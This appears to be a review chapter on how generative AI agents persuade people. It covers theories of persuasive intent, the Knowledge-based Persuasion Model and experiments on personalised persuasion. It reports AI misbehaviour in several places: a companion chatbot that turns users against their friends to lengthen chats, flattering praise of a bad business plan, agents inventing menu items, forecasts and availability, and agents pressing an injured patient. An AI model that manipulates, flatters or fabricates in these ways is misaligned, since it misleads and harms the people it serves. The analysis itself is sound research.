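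People often intend to persuade someone without choosing the arguments themselves. A sales manager, for example, may tell an employee to win over a customer and leave the arguments to the employee, who can drop one that turns out to be false. But when a generative agent makes the argument, no one intends that particular argument.

When the purveyor does not know the attitude either, it intends only that its users will come to believe something, for some reason that the software supplies. Public librarians hope for much the same from their readers, but they do not thereby persuade them of what the books contain. McKenna's account is more convincing when the purveyor at least knows which conclusion the agent will argue for.

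### Designers, distributors and users

The word "purveyor" can also cover several parties with different aims. Fogg separated them in 1998. He argued that a machine, having no intentions of its own, can inherit a persuasive intent from people in three ways:

- Endogenous intent comes from the people who design or produce the technology. Fogg's example is a series of video games that aim to teach children good health habits.
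- Exogenous intent comes from someone who gives the technology to another person, such as a mother who buys her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become more organised.
- Autogenous intent comes from the user, for instance someone who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating.

A system's persuasive intent can come from more than one source. Fogg imagined an office recycling bin that thanks people for their waste paper, whose persuasive intent would come from both its designers and the managers who install it. He kept intention central in his later book *Persuasive Technology*, which has a section titled "Persuasion Is Based on Intentions, Not Outcomes".

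Fogg advised researchers to concentrate on endogenous intent, because designers who want to persuade build their strategies into the product. He thought that with the other two kinds of intent, persuasive power depends heavily on things outside the technology. In the organiser example, any nagging has to come from the boy's mother. Generative agents do not fit this pattern. A developer can build a general-purpose model with no persuasive aim, and a clinic can add one with a sentence in the system prompt. The clinic supplies the goal, but the techniques come from the model's training. A user can also supply a goal by typing a request.

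### Four cases

**An operator names the target belief.** Suppose an energy company uses a system prompt to instruct an agent to convince customers that a fixed tariff suits them best. If a customer is convinced, this is persuasion on every account, and the accounts differ only on whether the company or the agent persuaded her. They differ more when the agent disobeys, as agents in some experiments have. Suppose it tells a customer that the variable tariff is cheaper, and she believes it. McKenna's view implies that the company tried to persuade her and its tool failed. On the functional account, the agent did not try to persuade her that the fixed tariff was best, because it never argued for it. By Burtell and Woodside's definition, the agent persuaded her that the variable tariff was cheaper.

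An operator may ask only that an agent keep users engaged for longer. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, is an example. According to Burtell and Woodside, its architecture explicitly optimises for the number of conversational turns per session. An in-house study found an average of 23, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Suppose a similar agent keeps users talking longer by encouraging them to think that their friends do not understand them. The operator intended to change behaviour, since it wanted people to chat for longer, and that is enough for Fogg to call the technology persuasive.

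But nobody intended the belief about friends. Even McKenna's general intention is missing, because the operator did not care whether users had reasons for anything. On the functional account, this is still persuasion, since the agent encourages the belief because it lengthens conversations. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses this possibility of manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. Once the operator learns what the agent is doing, it can no longer plead ignorance if it leaves the agent running, though it may still not intend the harm.

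**Training can produce a flattering model even when nobody asks for persuasion.** Suppose a developer trains a model on users' ratings, and users tend to rate praise highly. One user shows the model his plan to open a restaurant. The model calls the plan excellent, and he becomes confident enough to leave his job. The developer wanted satisfied users, the operator wanted a helpful assistant, and the user wanted an opinion. None of them intended to make him favour the plan. Fogg's account requires intent, so on that account the model did not persuade him, just as rain does not persuade people to buy umbrellas. Unlike rain, however, the model was shaped by what people like.

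The functional account does not settle the case either, because training favoured praise for earning high ratings, not for convincing people. If users rate praise highly because they believe it, its power to convince partly explains why the model produces it. If they merely enjoy it, the restaurant owner's new confidence is a side effect. A definition based on effects avoids this problem, since his belief changed either way.

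On Sunday evening, a man asks an agent to talk him into going for a run the next morning, whatever excuses he makes. The intent is autogenous because he is using the agent on himself, much as he might put his alarm clock across the room. McKenna's conditions can cover this case too if the man counts as the purveyor, because he intends to be moved by reasons he has not yet heard.

His request does not cover everything the agent might argue, however. If the agent also argues that he needs new running shoes, the intent to persuade him comes from the operator, perhaps a shoe company. And on Monday morning he may say that his knee hurts and he wants to stay in. If the agent keeps arguing, it is acting on what he wanted on Sunday against what he wants now. A human coach would have to decide whether the knee was one of the excuses he had in mind when he asked, and describing the agent as his tool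 does not settle that question.

### Who answers for a harmful argument

Suppose a real patient follows the agent's advice about exercise and injures her knee. The hospital told the agent to persuade her, but nobody there wrote or saw the argument. McKenna's view focuses on the purveyors, who might include both the hospital and the model's developer. Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that traditional models of responsibility suffice when developers, users and a system's own learning all influence an outcome. He suggests that "more distributed models of responsibility" may be needed to address the resulting gap.

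If several parties share responsibility, we still have to decide how much each one bears, and one sensible guide is what each could have changed. The hospital chose the goal and the patients, and it could have told the agent to stop and call a nurse when anyone mentioned pain. The developer had more control over how readily the model gives confident medical advice. The patient had the least control, and probably the least reason to suspect that no clinician had approved what she heard.

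The functional account treats the agent itself as a persuader, but this alone does not excuse the people behind it. Pepp and colleagues identify the algorithm as the manipulator but hold the companies that produce such algorithms responsible for taking precautions before release. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they did not intend, even though the dog did the biting. The functional account does, however, need to base people's responsibility on something other than intention, such as negligence or control.

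Legislators have faced a similar choice. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the European Parliament's 2023 wording for the EU's AI Act, which concerns techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Because an effect is enough, a regulator would not have to prove that anyone wanted the distortion. But the wording also describes the techniques as working beyond a person's consciousness or being "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The flattering model fits neither description well, because the restaurant owner could see the praise and nobody meant it to mislead him.

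How researchers define persuasion also affects what they test. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, so their results apply most directly to cases where an operator names a target belief. A developer that ran only tests of this kind could miss a companion chatbot that turns users against their friends or a model that praises bad business plans. If the developer instead counted every change of belief, its results would include users who had only learned a fact, such as the capital of Australia.

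For agentic persuasion, the functional account is the most useful of these. On this account, an agent attempts to persuade when its instructions or training steer its words towards changing someone's mind or behaviour in a particular direction. This covers the energy company's agent, the companion and the running coach without implying that any of them wants anything. The flattering model remains a borderline case, but researchers can measure how much its praise changes people's beliefs without agreeing on whether to call it persuasion.

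## How an agent's information shapes what it says and how people respond

Suppose a university lends its students small desk robots that run on a language model. Jonas, a student, has a statistics exam in five weeks and plans to start revising in the final week. The university wants the robot to persuade him to start now. It can decide what information the robot has about itself, Jonas and the course, but it does not write the robot's arguments. Vonschallen and colleagues' Knowledge-based Persuasion Model (KPM) is a theory that an agent's knowledge shapes its persuasive behaviour, which in turn shapes the user's response.

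### What the agent has to work with

In the KPM, "knowledge" means the information an agent has taken in and uses to generate its behaviour. Embedded knowledge consists of patterns the language model learned in training. The robot can explain a t-test without help from the university because its training text covered statistics. Situated knowledge reaches the model through the system prompt, documents or the conversation. The date of Jonas's exam is situated knowledge because it was not in the training text.

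An operator can change situated knowledge quickly. The university can add the exam date to the system prompt in a minute. For longer material, such as the course handbook, it can use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's latest message and adds them to the model's input. If Jonas asks whether regression will be on the exam, the software finds the page that lists the exam topics.

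Changing embedded knowledge takes more work. A developer can select different training text or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as transcripts of good tutoring. The university can't read what a fine-tuned model learned from those transcripts the way it can reread its system prompt.

Embedded and situated knowledge can overlap. In the physiotherapy experiment, Vonschallen and colleagues gave some versions of ChatGPT a paragraph on the benefits of physiotherapy. These versions tended to make more detailed arguments earlier in the conversation. But 13 of the 14 dialogues promoted the benefits, with or without the paragraph, possibly because the model had already learned about them in training. Adding facts to a prompt may therefore give the model little new information.

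The KPM also sorts knowledge by its subject:

- Self-knowledge concerns the agent's own role, personality and abilities. One physiotherapy prompt described an adviser who states opinions confidently "without being too aggressive".
- User-knowledge concerns the person. In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen and colleagues gave some agents the participant's demographic details, questionnaire answers about how readily the participant conforms, and transcripts of earlier conversations. They told the agents to use this information only implicitly, so as not to seem intrusive.
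- Context-knowledge covers everything else about the situation, including facts about the topic, persuasion techniques and the surroundings. An agent in a nursing home might use the programme of upcoming events to encourage a resident to attend therapy.

In *Knowledge-Based Design Requirements for Generative Social Robots in Higher Education*, Vonschallen, Oberle and colleagues (2026) interviewed six students and six lecturers about what a tutoring robot would need. All twelve wanted the robot to motivate students, and three students mentioned that it could get them to start studying. The interviewees thought it should have information about a student's goals, progress and mood, as well as the lecture materials and suitable teaching methods. One student welcomed reminders, but not at six in the morning or eleven at night, and another insisted that students should decide when they have studied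 enough.

The participants were describing what they wanted from a robot they had only seen in videos. The researchers asked about self-, user- and context-knowledge in turn, so the interviews could not show whether this is the best way to divide the information. No one tested whether a robot with all three kinds of knowledge would behave as the participants hoped.

### From information to words, voice and gesture

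The second step of the KPM, the agent's persuasive behaviour, has two parts. Message content includes the number, length and quality of the arguments and the strategies behind them. Delivery includes tone of voice, speaking speed, gaze, facial expression and gesture.

Vonschallen and colleagues argue that the strategies an agent can use depend on what it knows. To remind Jonas of a promise, the robot needs a record of what he promised. To tell him truthfully that most of the class has started revising, it needs information about the other students. If the university gives it a guide to persuasion techniques, it might try the foot-in-the-door technique, getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one.

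A language model can produce the sentence "most of your classmates have already started" without any information about them. In *Knowledge is power?*, some agents that lacked details of a nutrition plan recommended smoothies that were not on its menu, and others quoted growth forecasts for fictional companies. Knowledge makes an agent more likely to use some strategies. An agent without that knowledge can still use them, but what it says is more likely to be false.

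Delivery depends on the agent's body as well as its information. In the physiotherapy experiment, ChatGPT wrote stage directions in brackets, choosing from four facial expressions and three speaking speeds. It chose more varied expressions when the prompt described an outgoing, enthusiastic adviser. No robot performed these directions. If Jonas's robot has a fixed plastic face, an instruction to be expressive can change only its words and perhaps its voice. The evidence that gaze, gestures and facial expressions make robots more persuasive comes from robots that did not generate their own behaviour, so it may not apply to a generative agent, which might smile at the wrong moment.

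### How the user responds

The KPM distinguishes Jonas's attitude towards the robot, including whether he trusts it, likes it and finds it useful, from his attitude towards its message, including whether he thinks its arguments are good and credible. Together, these attitudes are supposed to determine persuasion effectiveness, meaning how much his feelings, beliefs or behaviour change. For example, he might dread statistics less, come to believe that early revision works, or open his lecture slides that evening.

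These changes can occur separately. For example, Jonas could accept every argument and still watch a film. The definition also includes gains in knowledge about the topic, so, like other definitions based on effects, it does not distinguish persuading from informing.

After their first test of the model, Vonschallen and colleagues suggested that an agent might also influence decisions without making people like or trust it more. Jonas, for instance, might start revising just to stop the robot from asking.

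A context layer, distinct from context-knowledge, surrounds these three steps. It includes the agent's appearance and authority, the task's difficulty and rewards, the user's expertise and motivation, and the environment, including the room's temperature. Noise from Jonas's flatmates watching football next door affects him whether or not the robot has any information about it. The noise also becomes part of the robot's context-knowledge if its microphone picks up the sound and the robot suggests going to the library.

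To study an agent with the KPM, researchers must be able to adjust the agent's knowledge, observe its behaviour (usually through transcripts), measure the user's attitudes and any change in attitudes or behaviour, and document and control the context. The university could do all this with its own robots, but outside researchers studying a commercial companion app usually could not, because they cannot edit its system prompt or read other people's conversations. The KPM is therefore better suited to experiments with purpose-built agents than to audits of products already on the market.

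### Changing one item at a time

Suppose the robot's system prompt at first contains only its role as a study assistant and an instruction to encourage early revision. Jonas tells the robot that he works better under pressure. The table gives invented replies, each based on one change to this setup.

| What changes | Kind of knowledge | How the university changes it | What the robot might say |
|---|---|---|---|
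| Nothing | The starting point | No change | "If you start early, you have time to find out what you don't understand." |
| The robot's role becomes that of a fellow student | Self-knowledge | Edits the system prompt | "Come on, let's get the first lecture out of the way together." |
| Jonas scored 3 out of 10 in a quiz on hypothesis testing | User-knowledge | Adds his quiz results to the prompt | "You lost seven points on hypothesis testing. Shall we start there?" |
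| The exam covers 12 lectures | Context-knowledge, about the topic | Retrieves a page of the handbook | "That's two or three lectures a week if you start now, or nearly two a day in the last week." |
| A guide to the foot-in-the-door technique | Context-knowledge, about persuasion | Adds the guide to the prompt | "Just give me ten minutes on the first lecture." |
| Transcripts of tutors who mostly ask questions | Embedded knowledge | Fine-tunes the model | "How did it go the last time you left everything to the final week?" |

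The handbook gives Jonas a calculation he can check, so it may improve his opinion of the message without affecting how he feels about the robot. The quiz result is also relevant, but he may not have realised the robot had access to it, so he could find the argument better and trust the robot less. The robot may sound friendlier as a fellow student, but it might then claim that it crammed for its own exams last year. The ten-minute request might get Jonas to open his slides even if he still believes in working under pressure.

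A researcher would need many conversations with each version to draw conclusions, because the wording of the replies varies even when the input stays the same. Even then, Jonas might give the robot from the first row the missing information himself, for example by mentioning his quiz result in his second message. This happened in *Knowledge is power?*, where agents without user profiles also personalised their arguments, using what participants had told them.

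Changing one item at a time also doesn't show how the items interact. A robot acting as a fellow student might joke about the quiz result, while one acting as an examiner might treat it as a warning. Vonschallen and colleagues suspect that the effect of self-knowledge depends on the other kinds of knowledge. To test every combination of the five changes in the table, the university would need 2⁵, or 32, versions of the robot and enough students for each.

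### What the model takes from earlier theories

Explaining persuasion through what people know comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that earlier theories had ignored people's knowledge of persuaders' goals and tactics. A shopper who reads "only two left" may recognise a sales tactic and ignore it. According to Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, in *The Washing Knowledge Model*, both sides in Friestad and Wright's model draw on knowledge of the topic, of persuasion and of each other. The shopper's response is called coping, but it does not have to be resistance. A shopper can recognise the tactic and still buy the shoes because they fit.

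In the KPM, the seller's knowledge of the shopper becomes user-knowledge, while knowledge of the topic and of persuasion becomes part of context-knowledge. Vonschallen and colleagues added the agent's knowledge of itself and of its physical surroundings. A language model may need to be told that it is a shop assistant and is in a shop, which a human shop assistant would already know.

Nielsen and colleagues report a criticism that research on the older model focused on the target and neglected the persuader's knowledge and strategies. The KPM fills this gap but gives less attention to the target. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. In the KPM, "persuasion literacy" is only one of several user attributes in the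 context layer. Yet Jonas's response to the ten-minute request may depend heavily on whether he recognises the technique and whether he thinks the university cares about his grade or about its dropout figures.

In the Persuasive Robots Acceptance Model (PRAM), people respond to a robot as well as to its advice. Ghazali and colleagues built it on the Technology Acceptance Model, an older theory in which people's willingness to use a technology depends largely on how useful and easy to use they find it. They added trust, liking, compliance and reactance (irritation at being pushed). In their charity experiment, trust and liking improved the model's predictions of whether people would accept the robot, but reactance did not.

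This result concerns acceptance, so it does not confirm the KPM's assumption that trust and liking also predict persuasion. The KPM's list of user responses leaves out reactance, which a student might well feel towards a robot that brings up revision every evening.

The KPM adds to both theories by linking the information an operator supplies to the behaviour an agent generates. If the robot gives Jonas bad advice, the university can look for missing or wrong information as well as study how he reacted. Whether withholding information can also protect users is a separate question.

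### Limits of the model

"Knowledge" is partly a metaphor. People can know only what is true, but a wrong exam date entered by the university still counts as the robot's context-knowledge. "You are assertive" is an instruction, not something the robot has discovered about itself. The robot also has a goal, to get Jonas to revise early, which probably affects its words more than his quiz result does. Every version of the agent in both the physiotherapy study and *Knowledge is power?* had the task of persuading, so neither study could show how much difference the goal makes.

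Vonschallen and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by defining agent knowledge as the information an agent uses to generate behaviour. They took the idea from older knowledge-based systems, which combined stored facts and rules with methods of inference. But the term can still mislead an operator. For example, they suggest that an agent's self-knowledge about its limitations may enable it to refrain from giving medical advice. In practice, this self-knowledge would probably be an instruction in the system prompt, and agents do not always follow instructions.

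A harder problem is that training can make an agent more persuasive without adding information about itself, the user or the topic. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a language model that was trained in simulated conversations with another model and rewarded after each turn according to how far the other model's beliefs had shifted. What it learned carried over to models it had not met in training, although the study does not show that the same would hold for people. If a developer successfully trained Jonas's robot this way, the robot could become more persuasive even if the university left its prompt and documents unchanged.

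Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick replies. This is even harder to describe as a change in the agent's knowledge, because the model that writes the replies stays the same.

Vonschallen and colleagues define embedded knowledge to include any pattern that a model acquires in training, and they call for studies of fine-tuning because their experiments varied only situated knowledge. But if every effect of training counts as knowledge, the claim that knowledge shapes behaviour becomes almost impossible to disprove. They also list the choice of language model as part of the context, so the same training falls under both knowledge and context. The theory would be clearer if it separated the information an agent has from what its training has rewarded it for doing.

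The KPM also leaves out the user's attempts to persuade the agent. For example, Jonas might say that he is exhausted and talk the robot into leaving him alone until Monday. Vonschallen and colleagues say they limited the model on purpose, because people persuade very differently from generative agents and including both would make it more complex. They leave room for later extensions, and researchers can already use the KPM to compare several persuasion attempts within a conversation.

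Researchers can confuse cause and effect if they ignore how users influence an agent. In *Knowledge is power?*, agents that complimented people more were also more persuasive. But the agents tended to compliment people who were already agreeing with them, so the agreement may have led to the compliments.

The middle step, the agent's behaviour, is the hardest to test. Vonschallen and colleagues left it out of their main statistical analysis because they knew of no reliable way to measure the behaviour that matters for persuasion. They cite Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken's review of 30 meta-analyses, which found that single features of a message, such as whether it tells a story, make little difference. As a partial substitute, they coded 72 conversations by hand for features such as personalised arguments and compliments. Two coders agreed closely, so people can recognise these features reliably.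 It is less clear which of them change a user's mind, and coding thousands of conversations by hand would take a long time.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an argument by Dehnert and Mongeau that persuasiveness scores are not comparable between systems that differ in interactivity. If one robot talks with Jonas for an hour and another sends him a single reminder, a difference in how much he revises does not show which robot had the better arguments.

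Some features of behaviour are easier to measure, such as the number of factual claims an agent makes. GPT-4o's counts of these claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 is a perfect match. In their later comparison of AI models with expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims also helped to predict which human persuaders were more effective. Slowing the AI down lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, but had little effect on their ratings of qualities such as empathy. The number of claims is close to what the KPM's middle step requires, which is a measurable feature of an agent's behaviour that researchers can link to the user's response. But it would miss much of what the robot does with Jonas, including its ten-minute request and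 its question about the last time he crammed, because neither contains a factual claim.

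## What experiments with generative agents have found

Researchers cannot fix a generative agent's lines as they could with scripted robots, so they must observe both what it says and how people respond. Vonschallen and colleagues have done this in three ways: they scripted the human side of a conversation, let twelve people talk freely with a robot, and then recorded nearly 300 open conversations to see whether an agent's information affects people's decisions.

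### One patient, fourteen agents

In the physiotherapy dialogues, the fictional patient refused twice, complained about her knee and finally said she felt as if she had the flu. GPT-3.5 wrote the agent's greeting and its reply to each of these four lines. The researchers produced 14 dialogues, one for each version of the prompt. The simplest prompt contained only the agent's task and the cues it could use. The others added one or more of these: an assertive personality, an expressive personality, the patient's age, her former job, the time of day, and the benefits of physiotherapy.

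The researchers gave the patient increasingly serious reasons for not attending, to see when the agents would stop urging her to go. All 14 stopped once she mentioned flu. When she mentioned knee pain, 11 still suggested an adjusted session. Some did so cautiously. The agent with the simplest prompt, for example, asked whether she had told her physiotherapist, who might be able to adapt the session. Three others strongly recommended an adjusted session, although nothing in their prompts indicated that one was available.

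In earlier work, physiotherapists and caregivers had told the group that a robot should try three times before giving up, but should not persist if this could cause physical harm. By this standard, some agents were too pushy about the knee and others gave up too soon. Four agents offered the patient an alternative right after her second refusal, before she had mentioned any symptom.

Vonschallen and colleagues also write that the agent did not try to persuade the patient when it knew her advanced age. Five of the prompts gave her age as 85, and those dialogues contradict the claim:

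| Dialogue | Other information in the prompt | Reply to the second refusal | Reply to the knee pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | Asked for the reason | Suggested something other than an adjusted session |
| 10 | Former job | Offered an alternative | Suggested an adjusted session |
| 12 | Former job, both personality traits | Asked for the reason | Suggested an adjusted session |
| 13 | Former job, time of day, benefits | Strongly recommended attending | Strongly recommended an adjusted session |
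| 14 | Former job, both personality traits, time of day, benefits | Asked for the reason and strongly recommended attending | Strongly recommended an adjusted session |

The claim seems to come from the agents' replies to the first refusal. Only the agents in dialogues 8 and 10 asked why the patient was unwilling, and both had been told her age. But the agents in dialogues 12, 13 and 14 were also told her age and did not ask at that point. The agent in dialogue 14 made the argument about strengthening the muscles around the knee, so it was speaking to a patient it had reason to treat as frail. In a preprint of the article, Vonschallen and colleagues say only that the agents in dialogues 8 and 10 may have been especially careful. Even this is uncertain, because they analysed only one dialogue per prompt, and the same prompt might have produced a pushier agent on another run.

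In a second study, 27 people read five of the dialogues and rated, among other things, whether each of the agent's 25 messages would have convinced them in the patient's place. They found the agents with prompted personality traits more convincing, apparently because these agents seemed more assertive and, to a lesser extent, more expressive. The agent that had the patient's age and former job was also more convincing, but by a smaller margin. Information about the time of day and the benefits of physiotherapy made no detectable difference.

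The raters gave 675 ratings, but all were of the same 25 messages. Only dialogue 10 represented knowledge about the patient. In that dialogue, the agent gave up after the second refusal, and it was the only one of the 14 dialogues in which the agent never mentioned the benefits of physiotherapy. The raters did not know the patient's age, so they could not judge how well the agent's remarks suited her. They may have liked something in the wording that had nothing to do with her age or job.

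The link between assertiveness and persuasiveness is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the four statements that measured assertiveness was that the message is motivating, which is close to saying that it is persuasive. The raters were also probably easy to persuade, since 26 of the 27 had had good experiences with physiotherapy.

### Twelve people and a robot

In the pilot study with the robot Pepper, Vonschallen and colleagues compared participants' decisions before and after a conversation, so they did not have to rely on people reading a dialogue and guessing whether it would have changed their minds. Each of the twelve participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 lessons among school subjects, and 400 grams of food among types of ingredient. After each division, the robot argued for the option that had received the least, and the participant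 divided the resources again.

Participants moved resources as the robot suggested in 22 of the 36 attempts (61%): nine of twelve for the meal, seven of twelve for the lessons and six of twelve for the charities. Several found its arguments too generic, and one said that common sense would have led to the same conclusions. The robot usually asked them to move only 10 francs, one or two lessons, or no more than 50 grams, and some may have agreed out of politeness because the request was so small.

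The robot kept arguing with participant 2 after two refusals but gave up with participants 9 and 10. All three were in the same experimental group, so the robot had the same system prompt each time. The difference must have come from the conversations or from chance in how the model picks its words.

Participant 9 was the only one who had previous experience of robots and the only one who said she would not use this robot in real life at all. In the interview, she called it unpersuasive because the interaction felt "too robot-like". Yet she followed its suggestion in all three tasks. She may have been unaware of its influence. She may also have changed her mind on her own, or taken being asked to divide the resources again as a hint that the researchers expected a change. Nobody in the study divided the resources twice without talking to the robot, so the results don't show how often people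 would have changed their answers anyway.

The researchers also tested whether clothing mattered. Four people met an undressed Pepper, four met it in a formal jacket and glasses, and four met it in the same outfit with a prompt that described the outfit and called the robot a professional adviser. Participants complied nine times out of twelve with the robot whose prompt described its outfit, seven times with the other dressed robot, and six times with the undressed one. But the undressed robot produced the largest average shift in resources, possibly because of two unusually large changes, which are enough to reverse the order when each group has only four people.

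The robot's speech recognition also got at least one word wrong in 92 of 234 spoken inputs. In roughly two thirds of these cases, the participant did not notice because the robot's reply made sense anyway. A fluent answer is therefore poor evidence that an agent has correctly recognized what the user said, which could matter if the error were in the name of a medicine.

### How far 113 people moved

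For the main study, *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen and colleagues moved the tasks online. Participants typed messages to Charlie, an agent that looked like Pepper and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o. Video clips of a real Pepper showed Charlie's gestures. Participants divided resources among three training programmes, three nutrition plans or three fictional companies, chatted with Charlie, and then divided the resources again.

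The researchers measured persuasion effectiveness as the share of the possible increase that took place:

**persuasion effectiveness = (final allocation − initial allocation) / (maximum − initial allocation)**

Suppose a participant plans six hours of exercise and gives one of them to cardio. After talking with Charlie, she gives cardio five. She has added four of the five hours she could have added, so the score is 4/5, or 80%. If she had dropped cardio entirely, the score would have been −1/5, or −20%.

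Charlie always had to argue for the option the participant had chosen least, picking one at random if there was a tie. This made the test hard in one respect, because participants had already shown that they cared least for that option, but it also gave the option more room to rise than to fall. A participant who first gave cardio no hours, for example, could not give it fewer the second time. Even if people had reshuffled their hours at random, the average score would have been above zero.

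Participants complied in 45.8% of the conversations, and the average score was 8.6%. If those who did not comply left their allocation unchanged, the others moved by about 19% on average. For someone who began with one hour of cardio, that is roughly one more hour. In the Pepper pilot, the researchers calculated the average increase of 32% relative to what the option had at the start, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Raising a charity's share of 100 francs from 20 to 26.40 is an increase of 32% by the pilot's measure and 8% by the formula.

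All the agents had basic information about their role and task. Some also had self-knowledge (here an outgoing, conscientious and assertive personality), user-knowledge or context-knowledge (details of the training plans, menus and companies). A few had more than one kind. Each *p*-value in the table is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if that kind of knowledge made no difference. Researchers usually call an effect significant if *p* is below 0.05.

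| Knowledge | Average score | Main change in the agent's messages | *p*, planned model | *p*, alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 6.4% | | | |
| Self-knowledge | 10.3% | Proposed a specific allocation in 49% of messages, against 31% without it | 0.099 | 0.055 |
| User-knowledge | 11.0% | Personalised suggestions in 48%, against 18% | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| Context-knowledge | 9.3% | Specific arguments in 85%, against 59% | 0.046 | 0.054 |

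The planned model was a statistical version of the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model that left out the agent's behaviour. For the alternative model, the researchers dropped the questions about Charlie's body language, which made less sense for an agent on a screen. This model fitted the data slightly better, and the effect of context-knowledge was no longer significant. The p-value barely changed, from 0.046 to 0.054, but a result that depends on whether the model includes ratings of gestures in video clips is not firm enough to rely on. The effect of user-knowledge was significant in both models.

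An agent's personality may still matter, despite the result for self-knowledge. The estimated total effect of self-knowledge was nearly as large as that of user-knowledge, but less certain. The researchers calculated that a study of this size had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting such an effect. The agent without a prompted personality may also have behaved much like the assertive, outgoing one by default, which would have reduced the difference between them.

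Differences between participants accounted for only about 13% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from differences among each person's three conversations. For example, a participant might give the flexibility programme three more hours and then refuse to move any money to a company. Because each participant talked to an agent with the same kinds of knowledge all three times, the agent's knowledge could explain only part of that 13%. The topic and the order of the tasks had no significant effect, so most of what made one conversation more persuasive than another remains unexplained.

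In the 72 conversations that the researchers coded by hand, an agent that paid a compliment in every message would have scored about 12 percentage points higher than one that never did, though the agents mostly complimented people who already agreed with them. People rated messages lower when the agent expressed understanding instead, but agents did this mostly with people who were resisting. In the Pepper pilot, the robot complimented people whether or not they complied. To separate cause from effect, researchers could randomly assign participants to agents instructed either to give compliments or not to.

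Besides inventing smoothies and growth forecasts, some agents told participants they would be available at any time, although the conversations ended with the study. Participants could check the menu but not the forecasts, because the company did not exist. The researchers did not test whether such inventions made people more likely to comply.

The sample and the tasks also limit what the study can show. Of the 160 people who completed it, the researchers excluded 47, including 27 who had skipped the conversations or missed them because of technical problems. The remaining 113 were 28 years old on average, 81 were women, and many were probably psychology students. They planned imaginary workouts and invested imaginary money, so nobody knows whether people who added cardio to their plans actually exercised more.

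### Personal data in debates

The effect of knowing about the user appears to fit an older and better-known result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States debated either GPT-4 or another participant on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

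The researchers compared every condition with debates between two people who had no information about each other. When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in those debates. Leaving out ties, this gives a 64.4% chance (1.812/2.812) that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent. Neither GPT-4 without the data nor humans with it differed significantly from the human opponents who had no data.

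Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data outperformed human opponents, and a later correction does not change this finding. They also originally concluded that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, but they had made an error in calculating the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the *p*-value for this comparison from 0.04 to 0.07. The estimated advantage is still large, at 48.7% higher odds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the data could have had almost no effect or could have more than doubled the odds.

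The debate format also makes the result harder to interpret, because participants had to write arguments for their assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to end up more convinced of that side. GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded partly by stopping people from persuading themselves. The length of its texts cannot explain its success, because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences per stage and human opponents wrote more. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, by contrast, much of the AI's advantage came from the amount it could write.

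*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that had explicitly implemented personalisation. An earlier study of political messages, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, reported no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to readers' characteristics. Hackenburg and colleagues later found only a small benefit of personalisation in conversation.

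### Personalised dialogue in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 isolated personalisation more carefully, and their results point in opposite directions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments. The researchers used real market data with the names removed, and chose stocks for which any ranking was defensible. Participants then discussed their choice with an AI that the researchers had assigned in advance to argue for one of the six possible rankings.

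For half of the participants, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same. Of the people who heard the adapted arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Their odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were about twice as high. The researchers also adapted the AI's manner of speaking to some participants' personalities, but this had no reliable effect on their rankings.

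People who heard the adapted arguments noticed the personalisation and reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy. This is closer to the case of participant 9, who gave the robot a poor review but followed its advice. In *Knowledge is power?*, by contrast, user-knowledge improved people's attitudes towards the agent and appeared to have part of its effect through those attitudes.

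In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that adapting explanations to the user could backfire. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' view. For some participants, it said it would explain things in terms of their background, and used analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. For some, it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

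The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either analogies or warmth made the assistant less persuasive, but adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. In all four groups, most people who had initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and the changes in style had no detectable effect on those decisions.

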